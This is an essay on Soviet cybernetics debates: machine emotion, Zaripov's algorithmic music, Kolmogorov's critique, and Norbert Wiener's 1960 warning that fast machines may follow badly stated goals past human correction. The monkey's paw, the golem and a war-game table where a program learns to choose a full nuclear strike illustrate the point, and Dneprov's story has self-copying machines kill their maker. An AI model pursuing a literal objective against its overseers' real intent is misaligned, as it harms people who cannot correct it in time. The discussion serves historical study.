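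Amosov's models extend Kolmogorov's functional argument to emotion, and Kolman's objection that a model of a function is not the function itself applies to them too. Amosov's units for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" are quantities that the system acts to raise or lower. This is enough to produce the behaviour of a creature that enjoys and suffers, but it leaves open whether the machine feels enjoyment or suffering.

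Amosov's department experimented with both simulated creatures and robots. A simulated creature needs no food, and its hunger is just a number that the programmer named "hunger". A robot with a battery does need to recharge. If a unit that detects low charge makes the robot abandon its errand and look for a socket, that unit does the same job as hunger in an animal and responds to an actual need. This is some reason to take a robot's "feelings" more seriously than a simulated creature's, though it does not prove that being short of charge feels like anything.

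Amosov proposed to start with what he called artificial intellect, a model of the brain's "semantic" program without the "emotional" one, and to leave a complete personality for later. The model would not yet have creativity or will, but he hoped it would take over much of the work of reading the rapidly growing scientific literature. If his theory is right, people would have to supply the machine's interests, because feelings determine which of the many things one recognises are worth pursuing.

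He also saw an advantage in machines without passions. He wrote that people think narrowly and subjectively and tend to get carried away, and that societies inherit these faults. Machines would also be narrow and subjective, because these faults come from selecting information, but they might not get carried away. He was not entirely sure of this, because a complex model has to teach itself and so alter its original programs, though he thought people could regulate that.

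### Beyond the human mind

Amosov made bolder claims than Glushkov about how capable machines would become. He held that a model's accuracy depends on the modeller's capacity relative to the complexity of the thing modelled. Because the human brain will not grow quickly, he argued, no person can model some systems, such as society, well. He saw almost no such limit for computers.

He also thought that computers would change how scientists combine their knowledge. Specialists had each described one small part of a problem in words, and only a genius could combine the parts in his head. With computers, each could write his part as a program, and the programs could be joined into one model. Amosov argued that such a model could be "smarter" than all its makers together, meaning that it could reveal new phenomena they had missed, because none of them could run so large a model in his head. For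 example, a heart physiologist and a kidney physiologist might each describe one organ correctly and still fail to foresee how the two would behave when joined.

Glushkov had kept humanity ahead of its machines by counting them as part of humanity. Amosov's comparison of the machine with its makers is more informative, but his claim in this form is fairly modest. A good weather program is smarter than meteorologists in the same sense, and nobody would call it a mind. Elsewhere in the booklet he used a more demanding definition, by which one system is smarter than another if it contains more models and more of the high storeys that hold general meanings.

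Amosov ended his survey of complex systems with a table of four classes: the cell, the organism with a cortex, human society, and a hypothetical system of machines. The organism can reorganise itself to a limited extent by forming new links in the cortex, and society can do so to a large extent through creative work. For the machines he wrote "unlimited self-organisation and spread", but added that this type might never come about.

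Amosov (1974) dropped this reservation in *Modeling of intelligence*, stating that "in the nondistant future" it would be possible to develop models with the same algorithmic structure as human intelligence, and that these would ultimately surpass it. Nothing his group had built by then came close to justifying a prediction of when this would happen. The theoretical argument that a larger model can represent more gives a reason to expect machines to know more than people, provided somebody supplies the knowledge. Amosov had pointed out in 1968 that models only rework information, and that new facts still have to come from experiments.

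## Can a machine create? Physicists, lyricists and computer music

In 1968 Amosov left creativity out of the artificial intellect he proposed to build first. By then, Soviet writers had been arguing for several years about whether a machine could be creative. Much of the passion in this debate came from a newspaper dispute that began in 1959 over an engineer who did not care for concerts.

### Nina, Yuri and the engineer

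In September 1959 the novelist Ilya Ehrenburg answered a letter from a reader called Nina in a column in *Komsomolskaya pravda*, the newspaper of the Communist youth league. Nina complained that the man she loved, an engineer called Yuri, avoided exhibitions and concerts and laughed at her enthusiasm for art. Ehrenburg took her side, writing that a person's inner life depends largely on how he spends his free time, and that a society which advances in technology but ignores social questions is heading for decay or catastrophe.

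Igor Poletaev, who replied for Yuri, was a lieutenant colonel in a military research institute and had written *Signal* (1958), the first Soviet monograph on cybernetics. In his memoir, which Pospelov and Fet published, he recalls coming across the column by accident. A colleague had shown him a report in the newspaper about a refrigerator that gave off more energy as heat than it drew from the mains, which the journalist took for a source of free energy. Poletaev typed a letter explaining that a refrigerator also moves heat from one place to another. It was still early and his family, who shared one room with him, were out, so he added half a page "In Defence of Yuri" and signed it "engineer".

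The newspaper printed the half page on a Sunday that autumn. Poletaev had written that the age demanded the whole of a person and left no time for exclaiming over Bach and the poet Alexander Blok, whom he considered out of date. The editors removed a joke at Ehrenburg's expense and a suggestion that he had invented Yuri to teach his readers a lesson.

Poletaev recalled that his institute did no work for two or three days because everybody was arguing in the corridors. He estimated the split at about four for him to six against, and claimed that the capable people were on his side and the idlers on the other. He also said that the newspaper then printed only contributions that favoured Ehrenburg. Ehrenburg himself took part in public debates, and an Italian Communist paper picked up the subject. The dispute took five or six years to die down.

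The poet Boris Slutsky gave the two sides their names in "Physicists and Lyricists", which *Literaturnaya gazeta* printed on 13 October 1959. Scientific Russia's *13 октября 1959 года «Литературная газета» напечатала стихотворение Бориса Слуцкого* gives the opening in English as "Physicists are held in reverence, / Lyricists – let's be truthful – in the shade." Slutsky called this a law and proposed to watch coolly, without envy, as verse subsided like foam.

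Poletaev later wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the participants ever found out what the dispute was about. They seem to have confused two questions. The first was whether an educated person has a duty to care about art. Poletaev said he had been defending "freedom of choice", meaning that a poet has no right to tell a competent engineer that he is inferior. Poletaev was himself a cultured man who had perfect pitch, taught himself the violin and flute, painted, and read Dante in the original. The second question was whether art still mattered much beside science. His letter had gone well beyond defending freedom of choice on this question, and Slutsky's poem partly supported his view.

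Neither question is about machines, but many people defended art by arguing that it expresses something calculation cannot. A computer that wrote acceptable music would give some reason to doubt that belief.

### Zaripov's melodies

Rudolf Zaripov had got a computer to compose melodies that summer, a few weeks before Ehrenburg's column. According to Nautilus' *The Soviet Rebel of Music*, he played the cello at school, and at 18, while preparing for a music exam, he noticed that harmonising a melody follows patterns that can be stated mathematically. He wondered whether melodies did too. In 1959 he defended a dissertation in physics at Rostov and went to Moscow to program a Ural computer, the type that Dneprov's delegates imitate in the stadium, and to train programmers for military projects. He worked on music at night and titled the results "Ural Chants".

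Nautilus presents Zaripov as a rebel in a dangerous time, which fits the early 1950s better than 1959, when the Academy of Sciences already had its council on cybernetics. Sobolev himself presented Zaripov's four-page paper, *An algorithmic description of a process of musical composition* (1960), to the Academy's journal. Nautilus also calls it the first academic paper on composing by algorithm, which is doubtful because the Americans Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson, whose computer had produced a string quartet by 1957, published a book about their experiments in 1959.

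Zaripov had to put into exact form what a musician does by ear. Among his rules for a melody were these:

- Each phrase ends on one of the three main notes of the scale.
- Two large intervals, such as a fifth or a sixth, may not follow one another.
- No more than six notes in a row may move in the same direction, up or down.

Rules like these only forbid things, so a program can produce a tune by drawing notes at random and rejecting any that break a rule. In the invented example below, the phrase has five notes, starts on do, and may end on do, mi or sol.

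| Note drawn | Decision |
|---|---|
| sol | keep (a leap of a fifth) |
| mi, in the octave above | reject: a leap of a sixth straight after a fifth |
| fa | keep |
| re | keep |
| fa | reject: the phrase may not end here |
| mi | keep |

The phrase is do, sol, fa, re, mi. Nobody chose it, and a second run would almost certainly produce a different one. If a phrase has eight notes and each can be any of seven, there are 5,764,801 possible phrases, and the rule about endings still allows 2,470,629 of them. So the programmer, who knows the rules thoroughly, knows almost none of the tunes. But a tune can obey every rule and still be dull, because the rules only remove faults and don't make a melody good.

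Zaripov described a more flexible method in a later paper, *Моделирование транспозиции инвариантных отношений и музыкальных вариаций* (1973). He characterised a piece of music by a list of parameters, such as its range, its metre and how often each interval occurs. He defined a type of music, such as the waltz or the Strauss waltz, by the values that nearly all pieces of that type share. To imitate a type, the program kept these values fixed and picked the others at random. For a waltz, it would keep three beats to the bar but might vary the range. The computer printed each melody with the list of rules used to generate it.

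In the 1970s, according to Nautilus, Zaripov also had computer melodies broadcast on the radio along with similar ones by professionals, and listeners often preferred the computer's. The article doesn't give the number of listeners or their votes, so we can't judge how strong the preference was. In his 1973 paper, Zaripov mentions arranging a comparison of this kind to overcome listeners' prejudice against machine-written music, which was a sensible precaution. His 1973 program wrote single-voice melodies eight bars long. If the radio melodies were like these, the professionals had little room to show their skill, and the result shows only that the computer wrote decent short tunes.

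### Seventy songs

In "Automata and Life" (1961), Kolmogorov criticized a method of composing music by computer that he had met in American publications and occasionally in Soviet ones. He exempted Zaripov's work by name. In the translation by Berg and colleagues, he describes programmers storing the notes of, say, 70 songs. The machine takes the first four notes of one song, finds all the songs that contain the same four notes in the same order, picks one of these at random and copies the note that comes next. It then repeats the search with the second to fifth notes of the resulting sequence, and so builds a new tune note by note.

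Kolmogorov asked what would happen if the machine matched seven notes in a row, or only two. Hardly any two pieces share seven consecutive notes, so a machine that had begun a song would have to reproduce it to the end. With two notes, the machine would have so many choices at every step that the result would be cacophony, because the same pairs occur in so many pieces.

He gave no figures, but a rough calculation supports him. Suppose the 70 songs have 50 notes each, or about 3,500 places to look, and each note can be any of seven.

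| Notes matched | Possible groups | Average number of places per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | about 71 |
| 4 | 2,401 | about 1.5 |
| 7 | 823,543 | about 0.004 |

Real songs use some groups of notes much more often than others, so matches are more common than this. Still, four notes is about the right length to give the machine some choice but not too much.

An example with only two songs is easy to work through by hand. With the notes of the scale numbered from 1 to 7, the songs are 1 2 3 5 5 3 1 and 5 6 2 3 4 2 1. The machine starts with the first two notes of the first song and chooses each new note by matching the last two. The pair 1 2 occurs only in the first song, where 3 follows it. The pair 2 3 occurs in both songs, and if the machine happens to pick the second, the next note is 4. From there only the second song matches, and the resulting tune is 1 2 3 4 2 1. This tune is in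 neither song, although every three neighbouring notes come from one or the other. If the machine matches three notes at a time, it just repeats the first song.

Kolmogorov made fun of people who seriously announced that a machine writes music that is more classical when it has more notes to match, and modern jazz when it has fewer. He thought they were mistaking a number in their own program for a musical style. This is a fair criticism of the claims people made for the method, but it is less damaging to the method as research. The method does measure how much of a style lies in short runs of notes, which is apparently a good deal.

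His main objection was that science could not yet define many of the ideas involved in the higher forms of human activity, let alone model something as complex as composing. If we try to compose by machine before we understand how living beings that want music differ from those that do not, he argued, we model only outward features.

Kolmogorov could demand an account of wanting music without giving up his proposal to define thinking by what a system does, because the want can be observed in behaviour. People who want music go out of their way to hear it, ask for some pieces again and get tired of others, and a composer crosses out most of what he tries. By Kolmogorov's definition a good tune should count in a machine's favour, but wanting music involves much more behaviour than producing a tune. He had no account of that want, just as he had none of thought in general.

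The dilemma about long and short matches turned out to be a limitation of the method. According to Nautilus, recent programs learn the statistical structure of music by filling in blanks in a vast collection of pieces, so they do not need to find the same notes in the same order in a small stock. The objection about wanting music applies to them as it did to the 70 songs.

### What a listener recognises

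Zaripov's later work went some way towards what Kolmogorov had asked for. By 1973 he belonged to a psychological institute in Moscow, according to the record of his *On the algorithmization of musical variations* (1973), and he used the computer to study how people recognise a theme in a variation on it. He thought this was one case of a far more general ability to recognise relations. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had trained a hen to peck grain from the larger of two discs. When he replaced both discs with others of different sizes, the hen still chose the larger, so it had learned a relation between them. Similarly, a person who struggles to recognise a familiar clearing under snow finally does so by the position of the trees.

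Zaripov called the features that a variation keeps from its theme invariants. In the simplest case, a figure moves up the scale. Moving do, re, mi, sol up one step gives re, mi, fa, la. Every note has changed, but the figure still rises by one step, one step and then two steps. Other changes in his list include a new metre, a switch between major and minor, and ornaments around the main notes. If enough of these changes are combined, the listener no longer recognizes the theme, and Zaripov wanted to find the threshold at which this happens.

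Computer melodies suited the purpose because nobody had heard them before and the program recorded exactly what it had altered. They were also plentiful. Zaripov remarked, in the language of the economic plan, that in gross output a machine could replace the most productive composer.

These experiments concern what people hear and explain little about why they want to hear it. They do replace vague words like "tuneful" with something testable, and Kolmogorov would presumably have approved. In his book *Cybernetics and Music* (1963), which Nautilus quotes, Zaripov called machines and cybernetic methods aids to man in investigating the secrets of creativity, and he did not claim that his machine was an artist.

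### "Comrades, are you serious?"

The argument about machine creativity reached its height in the 1963 collection *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*. Boris Bialik, a literary critic who wrote mainly about Maxim Gorky, contributed an article titled "Comrades, are you serious?" The mathematician Sobolev replied with "Yes, this is quite serious!" Bialik found it absurd to expect feelings and creative gifts from a machine, and Sobolev did not. Their dispute was much more specific than the earlier one over whether Yuri should go to concerts.

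Sobolev had presented Zaripov's paper to the Academy, and in 1961 he invited Poletaev to work at his mathematical institute in Novosibirsk. In a 1958 article, he and Lyapunov had written that a machine could take over any particular act of consciousness. That is a good reason to expect a machine to write a particular waltz, but a weaker reason to expect a machine composer. A composer performs a great many such acts over a lifetime, and Sobolev and Lyapunov doubted that a machine could take over all of them.

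People who care about literature can have a better reason than pride for disbelief like Bialik's. A reader of Blok takes the poems as coming from a man who was in love, or afraid, in a particular city. If a program had printed the same lines by chance, the reader would have learned nothing about anyone. On this view a poem is partly a communication, and a machine with no life of its own has nothing to communicate, however good its verses. Even people who love anonymous songs assume that somebody once meant them.

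This argument applies less well to music. Zaripov chose music as the art most convenient for modelling because a piece of music does not have to depict any particular thing. A pleasant eight-bar tune does not have to draw on its composer's life. His success with melodies was therefore little evidence about whether machines could write poems, and the lyricists' argument about poetry was no reason to doubt his results.

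### Recombining and creating

The most common Soviet argument against machine creativity was that a machine only rearranges what people have given it, by rules that people have written. Berg and colleagues made the same kind of claim even about machines that find a shorter method than the one they started with or reject a wrongly stated problem.

This describes Zaripov's program accurately, but it would also describe much human composition. Every melody rearranges a few notes. Composers also borrow whole tunes, sometimes perhaps without knowing it, and Zaripov gave a possible example. Tchaikovsky once explained the word "rococo" to a cellist as a light, untroubled joyfulness, and hummed a short, gavotte-like melody that became the theme of his *Variations on a Rococo Theme*. Zaripov set it beside the Russian folk song "Down the Piterskaya" and marked the places where the notes and accents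 coincide. He wrote that the likeness is visible on paper but hard to hear. The observation, which he got from a colleague, rests on a comparison of two short tunes, so it does not prove that Tchaikovsky had the song in mind. But if he did, few people would deny that he had created something.

Newness can't be the test either. The tune 1 2 3 4 2 1 was new, but nobody would call the machine that assembled it a composer. Programs can also produce things their programmers did not foresee, as Glushkov's examples showed. Ada Lovelace, whose remark about Babbage's engine became the standard objection, suggested in the same notes that the engine might compose elaborate music, apparently seeing no contradiction.

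In his 1958 encyclopedia article, which Pospelov and Fet reprint, Kolmogorov called the limits of replacing human thought by machines the most debatable question in cybernetics. He held that machines can, in principle, take over any area of mental work that has strict bounds and a formal description, and that the brain has no especially subtle operations that would prevent this. For him, the difference in principle was that machines do auxiliary work for ends that people have set. If he is right, a machine can do the combining, and the composer's part is to know what the combinations are for.

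A composer decides which combinations to keep. Zaripov's program also keeps some notes and rejects others, but by rules he took from existing music. Composers learn such rules too, and some of them then change the rules. Harmony textbooks forbade parallel fifths, but Debussy wrote them because he liked the sound. A program will also produce parallel fifths if the programmer removes the check, but they will be mixed in with many other things, and the program has no way to choose them because it likes the sound. In Zaripov's radio trials, the listeners judged which pieces they liked.

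## Norbert Wiener in Moscow and his warning about machines

Kolmogorov wrote in 1958 that machines work for ends that people have set. Several Soviet authors found this reassuring, but Norbert Wiener thought it was the source of the problem, because people are bad at stating their ends exactly and a machine does not fill in what they leave out. He gave his reasons in the American journal *Science* on 6 May 1960. Seven weeks later he was in Moscow for a congress on automatic control. The Soviet press had been denouncing his field, cybernetics, only a few years earlier.

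### Too fast to correct

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. He thought it gave the public a false sense of safety, because people inferred from it that they could step in at any time and change a machine's course. For this reason they laughed at the English novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might take control of mankind.

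Wiener granted that, given enough time, people might be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they could build. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts to a wall only after hitting it. At 90 kilometres an hour a car covers 25 metres a second, so a driver who needs one second to react will hit a wall 20 metres away before braking. A faster car makes this worse unless the driver also reacts faster. Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to improve at the same rate as the machines.

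Wiener did not think the power to switch a machine off was enough, and he compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. The patient's muscles may be sound, but they send back no signals about their position, so he cannot stand up. An operator with a working switch is in the same condition if he does not know that he should use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In terms of the loop that Berg had described, the owner can send commands, but the reports reach him too late.

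### Winning on points

Most of Wiener's evidence came from games. The simplest draughts programs of the time gave fixed weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. A person could beat such a program repeatedly with the same trick. A learning program periodically searched the record of past games for the weights that would best have separated wins from losses, then played on with those. Glushkov's perceptron learned in a similar way, except that a teacher corrected it.

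Samuel's draughts program had learned to beat him, and Wiener took this to mean that such machines had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. Some control remained, since Samuel could still unplug the program and it could only play draughts. Wiener acknowledged that it was clumsy in the endgame because it used one strategy from start to finish, and that chess programs were still only respectable amateurs. Some of his friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but Wiener declined to give a date. The first machine to earn an American master's title did so in 1983, 23 years later.

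Wiener thought the mathematical theory of perfect play was a poor guide to real contests because it assumes the best possible opponent. Admiral Nelson won because he knew how inexperienced the continental fleets were, and a machine that studies past games can also learn its opponent's habits. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many levels of strategy a machine might eventually revise. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some higher level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

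Wiener worried about what would happen when somebody used such a program for war, which he considered quite likely. It could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because nobody would be left to use the lessons, so it would have to learn from war games. It would then be only as good as the rules for winning those games. Wiener gave no figures, but an invented game shows the difficulty. If a side scored a point for every enemy missile base it destroyed and lost a point for every base of its own, and the rules did not count cities, the program could win the game even if its own side's cities were destroyed.

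| Policy | Enemy bases destroyed | Own bases lost | Score | Own cities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited strike | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Full strike | 40 | 25 | 15 | 50 |

A program trained on thousands of such games will learn to choose the full strike. If each lost city also subtracts a point, the scores become 0, −1 and −35, and the program will learn to choose negotiation. This fix is easy only because the table has a column for cities. The people who write the rules of a real war game have to think of everything they care about, including things they have never had to put into words.

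### The monkey's paw

Wiener pointed out that folk tales and ghost stories had long dealt with this problem, since their magic usually takes a wish literally. In Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes back. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look for the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

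Wiener's main example was "The Monkey's Paw", a story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant major brings home from India a monkey's paw that grants three people three wishes each. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. A friend of the sergeant major takes the paw and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where the friend's son works arrives to say that the son has died in the machinery and that the company, while admitting no responsibility, is sending £200 as a consolation. The father then wishes for his son to come back, and when something knocks at the door, he uses the third wish to send it away.

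The monkey's paw does exactly what the father said. He asked for £200 but didn't say that he also wanted his son alive, because that seemed too obvious to mention. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere with must first make certain that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not a colourful imitation of it.

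Wiener's warning is harder to dismiss than Butler's because it is conditional. It applies only when a machine has a badly stated purpose and people cannot correct it in time. A slow machine with the wrong purpose is a nuisance that somebody will eventually stop. But "slow" is relative. The machinery in the bottle factory is not especially fast, but it is dangerous to its owner because news of the unsold bottles travels even more slowly.

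Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent, so as to be useful, and also submissive, but complete intelligence and complete submission do not go together. Wiener supposed that many a clever Greek slave must have ruled his Roman master. This argument fits poorly with the story of the monkey's paw. The slave gets his way because he has wishes, whereas the paw has none and ruins the father by obeying him. Wiener gave good reasons to expect literal obedience from the machines of 1960, but much less reason to expect them to acquire wishes, beyond the remark that they were operating at a higher and higher "psychological level".

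Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September, arguing that a machine is not a genie and has no will. This is a fair reply to the comparison with slaves, but it does not answer the example of the monkey's paw, which can do damage without a will.

At the end of the article, Wiener wrote that an individual scientist is part of a process in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so he can see only a small part of what his work will lead to. Wiener added that even someone who believes some knowledge is always better than none cannot assume that the faster we put new powers to use, the better.

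### The congress

The International Federation of Automatic Control held its first congress from 27 June to 7 July 1960. Delegates heard a week of papers at Moscow University, then visited factories and institutes in Kiev and Leningrad. Feigenbaum, who taught at Berkeley and later became a leading figure in American artificial intelligence research, described the congress from a delegate's point of view in *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*.

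The Soviet authorities were proud of hosting the congress and issued a commemorative stamp. At the opening session, a Deputy Premier spoke about the problems that automation would bring to "certain societies" that were not well equipped for it. He listed unemployment, the retraining of workers and the strain of relocating them. Feigenbaum reports that Western delegates found the welcoming speeches embarrassing. The Deputy Premier's speech was politically clever, though, because it acknowledged that machines could do serious social harm but placed all of that harm abroad.

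Delegates presented nearly 300 papers in five days. Interpreters translated them sentence by sentence, often into more than one language. In discussion, Soviet speakers tended to give 15- to 30-minute talks of their own. Feigenbaum had hoped to learn more from private conversations, but found them very hard to arrange. The organisers put all the foreigners in the Hotel Ukraina and the Soviet delegates in several other hotels, whose names they would not officially disclose. There was no message system, and most Soviet delegates did not wear their name tags. As far as Feigenbaum knew, no delegate got into Lebedev's computer institute, not even those with a written invitation from Lebedev, and one persistent Englishman was removed from the gate by force.

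Feigenbaum did reach a few people. Andrei Yershov, a programmer who was about to move to Novosibirsk, knew of the American languages IPL and LISP, which let programs work on lists of symbols as well as numbers, and wanted to start work on similar languages. He told Feigenbaum that his own centre seldom used the programs it had written to make programming easier, mainly because its machines could not read or print letters. Lev Gutenmakher, who was designing a machine to store and retrieve information by association, had recently written a popular book on the subject that sold very well in Moscow. Feigenbaum thought some of Gutenmakher's recent writing on imitating the brain was flamboyant, and found him hard to interview. Gutenmakher would not give the number of people in his laboratory, answering "Enough" and then, when pressed for an order of magnitude, "Large".

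Feigenbaum concluded that Soviet computer science lagged only slightly behind the West, and that its researchers understood the principles perfectly well but needed better access to machines.

### Wiener and his hosts

Wiener evidently got past the barriers that frustrated the other delegates. A photograph on the website for Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), a history of Soviet cybernetics, shows him in Moscow that year with Lyapunov and Gleb Frank, who directed the Academy's institute of biophysics. Feigenbaum, explaining Lyapunov's standing to American readers, called him "the Norbert Wiener of Russian cybernetics".

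Wiener also visited the editors of *Voprosy filosofii*, which had published Materialist's attack on him seven years earlier. The journal printed an account of their conversation in its ninth issue of 1960 and his article "Science and Society" in its seventh issue of 1961.

Other stories about the visit rest on recollection. Later accounts say Wiener lectured on brain waves to a packed hall at the Polytechnic Museum, the usual place in Moscow for popular science talks. The lecture is quite plausible, since he was working on the subject at the time, but the size of the crowd may be exaggerated. Russian mathematicians also like to quote him as saying that when he read Kolmogorov's papers he found his own thoughts in them. His exact words are uncertain, but the two men had independently worked out during the war how best to predict the next values of a fluctuating quantity, and Wiener acknowledged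 that Kolmogorov had published first.

### Kolman's preface

Soviet readers had encountered Wiener's warnings before he arrived. His second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, told the story of the monkey's paw and cautioned against letting a machine decide our conduct before we have examined the laws by which it acts. The 1958 Russian translation appeared under the book's subtitle, *Cybernetics and Society*, with a preface by Kolman. A Georgian translation, also with Kolman's preface, followed in Tbilisi in 1961.

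Kolman praised Wiener as an outstanding mathematician and attributed his wavering to his membership of the American bourgeois intelligentsia, who have to sell the fruits of their thinking. He credited Wiener with sympathising with the Spanish Republicans and the Chinese Communists and with taking no part in work on atomic weapons. He criticised Wiener for believing in bourgeois democracy, which Kolman, borrowing Lenin's words, called a paradise for the rich and a snare for working people. Kolman wanted readers to regret seeing capitalism cripple so bright a mind, and to hate capitalism more deeply as a result.

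Kolman treated Wiener's gloom in the same way. He traced talk of humanity's doom back to Schopenhauer and Nietzsche and said it had become popular with the defenders of imperialism, who found it increasingly hard to present capitalism as a blessing and preferred to say that everything is senseless and bound to perish. In his account, the scientist's pessimism was at bottom a justified fear for a social order that really was about to perish.

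This may explain why a person is pessimistic, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. Kolman did make two factual arguments. He denied that the second law of thermodynamics applies to the universe as a whole, and he held that life must have arisen on many other planets. Both points concern Wiener's remarks on the cosmos and don't address the danger he described in the bottle factory.

Kolman objected to Wiener's vocabulary for machines. He thought that expressions such as "learning machines" and "theory of learning" could confuse many readers, and that Wiener passed too quickly over the differences between a machine and an organism. This criticism is partly fair, since Wiener himself had said that he did not think the processes in the two were the same. But Wiener's warning does not depend on the word "learning", because the draughts program would still beat the person who wrote it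 even if it were described only as a program that changes its weights according to its results.

The preface shows that in 1958 Kolman still accepted Engels's definition of life in terms of protein. He wrote that anyone who extends the word "life" to machines might as well count tables as four-legged animals. He repeated the joke in his reply to Kolmogorov, but by then he no longer defined life in terms of protein.

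The Georgian editors kept Kolman's preface to guide readers, but added that ideas about cybernetics had changed since he wrote it and that some of his assertions were not final. They were sure that cybernetics would find its true homeland in the Soviet Union, where people would carry out what Wiener only dreamed of. In its summary, the publisher presents Wiener as optimistic about the science, provided that mankind lives in peace, and criticizes him for not understanding that capitalism was the main obstacle to its progress. Kolman's preface portrays him as much gloomier.

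Soviet readers could still find Wiener's warning in print. His first book, *Cybernetics*, stayed available in its cut Russian version, and Monoskop's reference page *Norbert Wiener* lists further Moscow editions from 1963 and 1968. *God and Golem, Inc.*, in which he repeated the monkey's paw and the argument about war games, came out in Russian in 1966. The translators called it *Creator and Robot*, leaving "God" out of the title.

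### Bottles and chandeliers

Wiener's Soviet editors had some grounds for reading him as a critic of capitalism. In *Cybernetics* he wrote that the answer to automatic factories was a society "based on human values other than buying or selling". The Deputy Premier's speech and Wiener's book were fairly close on unemployment. If machines take over routine work, it matters a great deal who owns them and what happens to the people they replace.

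The monkey's paw is much harder to read in this way. The owner of the bottle factory is a capitalist, but he goes bankrupt because he asked for as many bottles as possible when he wanted only as many as people would buy. Soviet planners knew this kind of mistake well. In 1959 Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as they could, because the plan measured their output in tons. No private owner was involved, and the factories were meeting a target that did not match what the planners wanted.

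Because people made those chandeliers, the mistake grew slowly enough for someone to notice and complain. Glushkov was soon planning an automated system to manage the whole economy. Given a target in tons, such a system would have found the heaviest possible chandelier much sooner than any factory director could, leaving less time for anyone to notice the mistake.

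## Who sets the goals: answers to the fear of losing control

Wiener feared that a fast machine would do exactly what people told it to do when they had meant something else. Soviet authors seldom discussed this danger. Most answered a more popular fear, that machines might one day have wishes of their own and turn against people. They usually replied that a machine has only the goals people give it. Kolman quoted Kolmogorov in support, but in 1961 Kolmogorov had given a reason to doubt this claim.

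### What it means to set a goal

Goal-setting means forming an aim of one's own rather than carrying out someone else's. A thermostat plainly doesn't do this, since it holds whatever temperature a person has chosen. Samuel's draughts program is less clear. Samuel gave it the aim of winning, but in a particular game it might try to get a piece to the far side of the board without being told to. An aim that serves another aim is a subgoal. A system sets goals in the full sense only if it can acquire an aim that serves no earlier one, or give up the aim it started with.

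Many Soviet authors wrote as if people had nothing to fear from a machine that couldn't set its own goals. But a machine that chooses only subgoals can still cause trouble. A robot cart ordered to reach a gate by the shortest path may drive through a flower bed, even though it has no wishes of its own, because the order didn't mention the flowers.

### Machines only serve

In the 1968 collection by Berg and colleagues, Kolman quoted against Kolmogorov the closing sentence of Kolmogorov's own 1958 encyclopedia article, which described machines as doing auxiliary work for people's purposes. Kolman called the sentence as valid as ever. He wrote that no machine can set itself a problem that its constructors did not set. In his view, a machine may write its own program or put forward a scientific hypothesis, but only because somebody programmed it to. In the foreword, Berg, Kolman and Pekelis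 extended the claim to what they called the almost fantastic case of machines that copy themselves or build improved versions.

The argument has three steps:

1. Everything a machine does follows from its program.
2. People wrote the program for a purpose.
3. So whatever the machine does serves that purpose.

The third step follows only if the people who wrote the program got it right. Kolman gave a counterexample in the same article, a story from one of Wiener's lectures. A rabbi in the time of the Emperor Rudolph II makes a golem, a clay slave, to chop wood and carry water. It moves as long as a note with the name of God is in its mouth. One day the rabbi goes out and forgets to remove the note, and the golem chops up his furniture and floods his rooms. The golem has no purposes of its own and does this damage by continuing the two tasks the rabbi gave it.

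Berg and his co-editors also mentioned machines that refuse to solve a wrongly stated problem. Such a refusal can protect people from their own mistakes when the mistake is a contradiction. If someone asks for a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 metres and an area of 15 square metres, a program can report that there is none. But the order in Wiener's bottle factory, to produce as many bottles as possible, contains no contradiction. A machine could recognise it as a mistake only if it knew something about the owner's finances and what he wanted from his factory.

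Berg had given a more practical version of the argument in 1960. He wrote that mechanisms and automata serve people and not the other way round, and complained that some sociologists overlooked this. But he held that technical improvements are useful only in the hands of qualified people who know what they can want. A program-controlled lathe, for example, works better the more logical and expert its instructions are. He ranked people first among the conditions for technical progress, followed by the organisation of work, the production process, mechanisation, the supply of energy and finally automation. He warned that automation would not help if any of the others was missing.

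Berg came closer to Wiener than Kolman did, because he made good results depend on good instructions. But he was thinking of an engineer who knows what part he needs but may describe it badly. He defined the task of cybernetics as recommending the best ways to reach a given aim as fast as possible, and did not ask how people should check the aim itself.

Ivan Artobolevsky, a leading Soviet specialist on machines, and his colleague Aron Kobrinsky pointed out in the 1968 collection that precise instructions have limits too. An electronic controller can calculate the dimensions of a part to any number of decimal places, but a machine tool that works in millimetres can use only the first one or two, because the metal bends and expands with heat and the tool wears down. To gain one more decimal place, the controller would have to use the theory of elasticity, chemistry, heat treatment and machine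 design. They offered this as a reason to doubt that thinking machines were near. It also means that a machine still has to carry out its plans in materials that are slow and difficult to work, which gives people some time to intervene in a factory but hardly any in a missile exchange.

### Dneprov's crabs

In Anatoly Dneprov's story "Crabs on the Island", machines start with a human purpose and then depart from it. *Znanie-sila* printed the story in November 1958, two and a half years before "The Game". An engineer called Cookling lands on a deserted island with an assistant, a supply of metal and a small mechanical crab. The crab looks for metal and builds copies of itself from it. Cookling explains that any lathe can make parts for lathes like itself, and that he has merely designed a machine that makes a complete copy of itself. He wants a weapon that will eat the enemy's tanks and guns.

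Cookling doesn't know how to design the best crab, so he has the crabs compete on the island. Copying is slightly inexact, so the crabs differ. When the loose metal runs out, they have to take each other apart, and he expects the better fighters to survive. The crabs fight and grow larger. The last one is a giant that can't copy itself because there is nothing left to build from, and it kills Cookling for the metal in his teeth.

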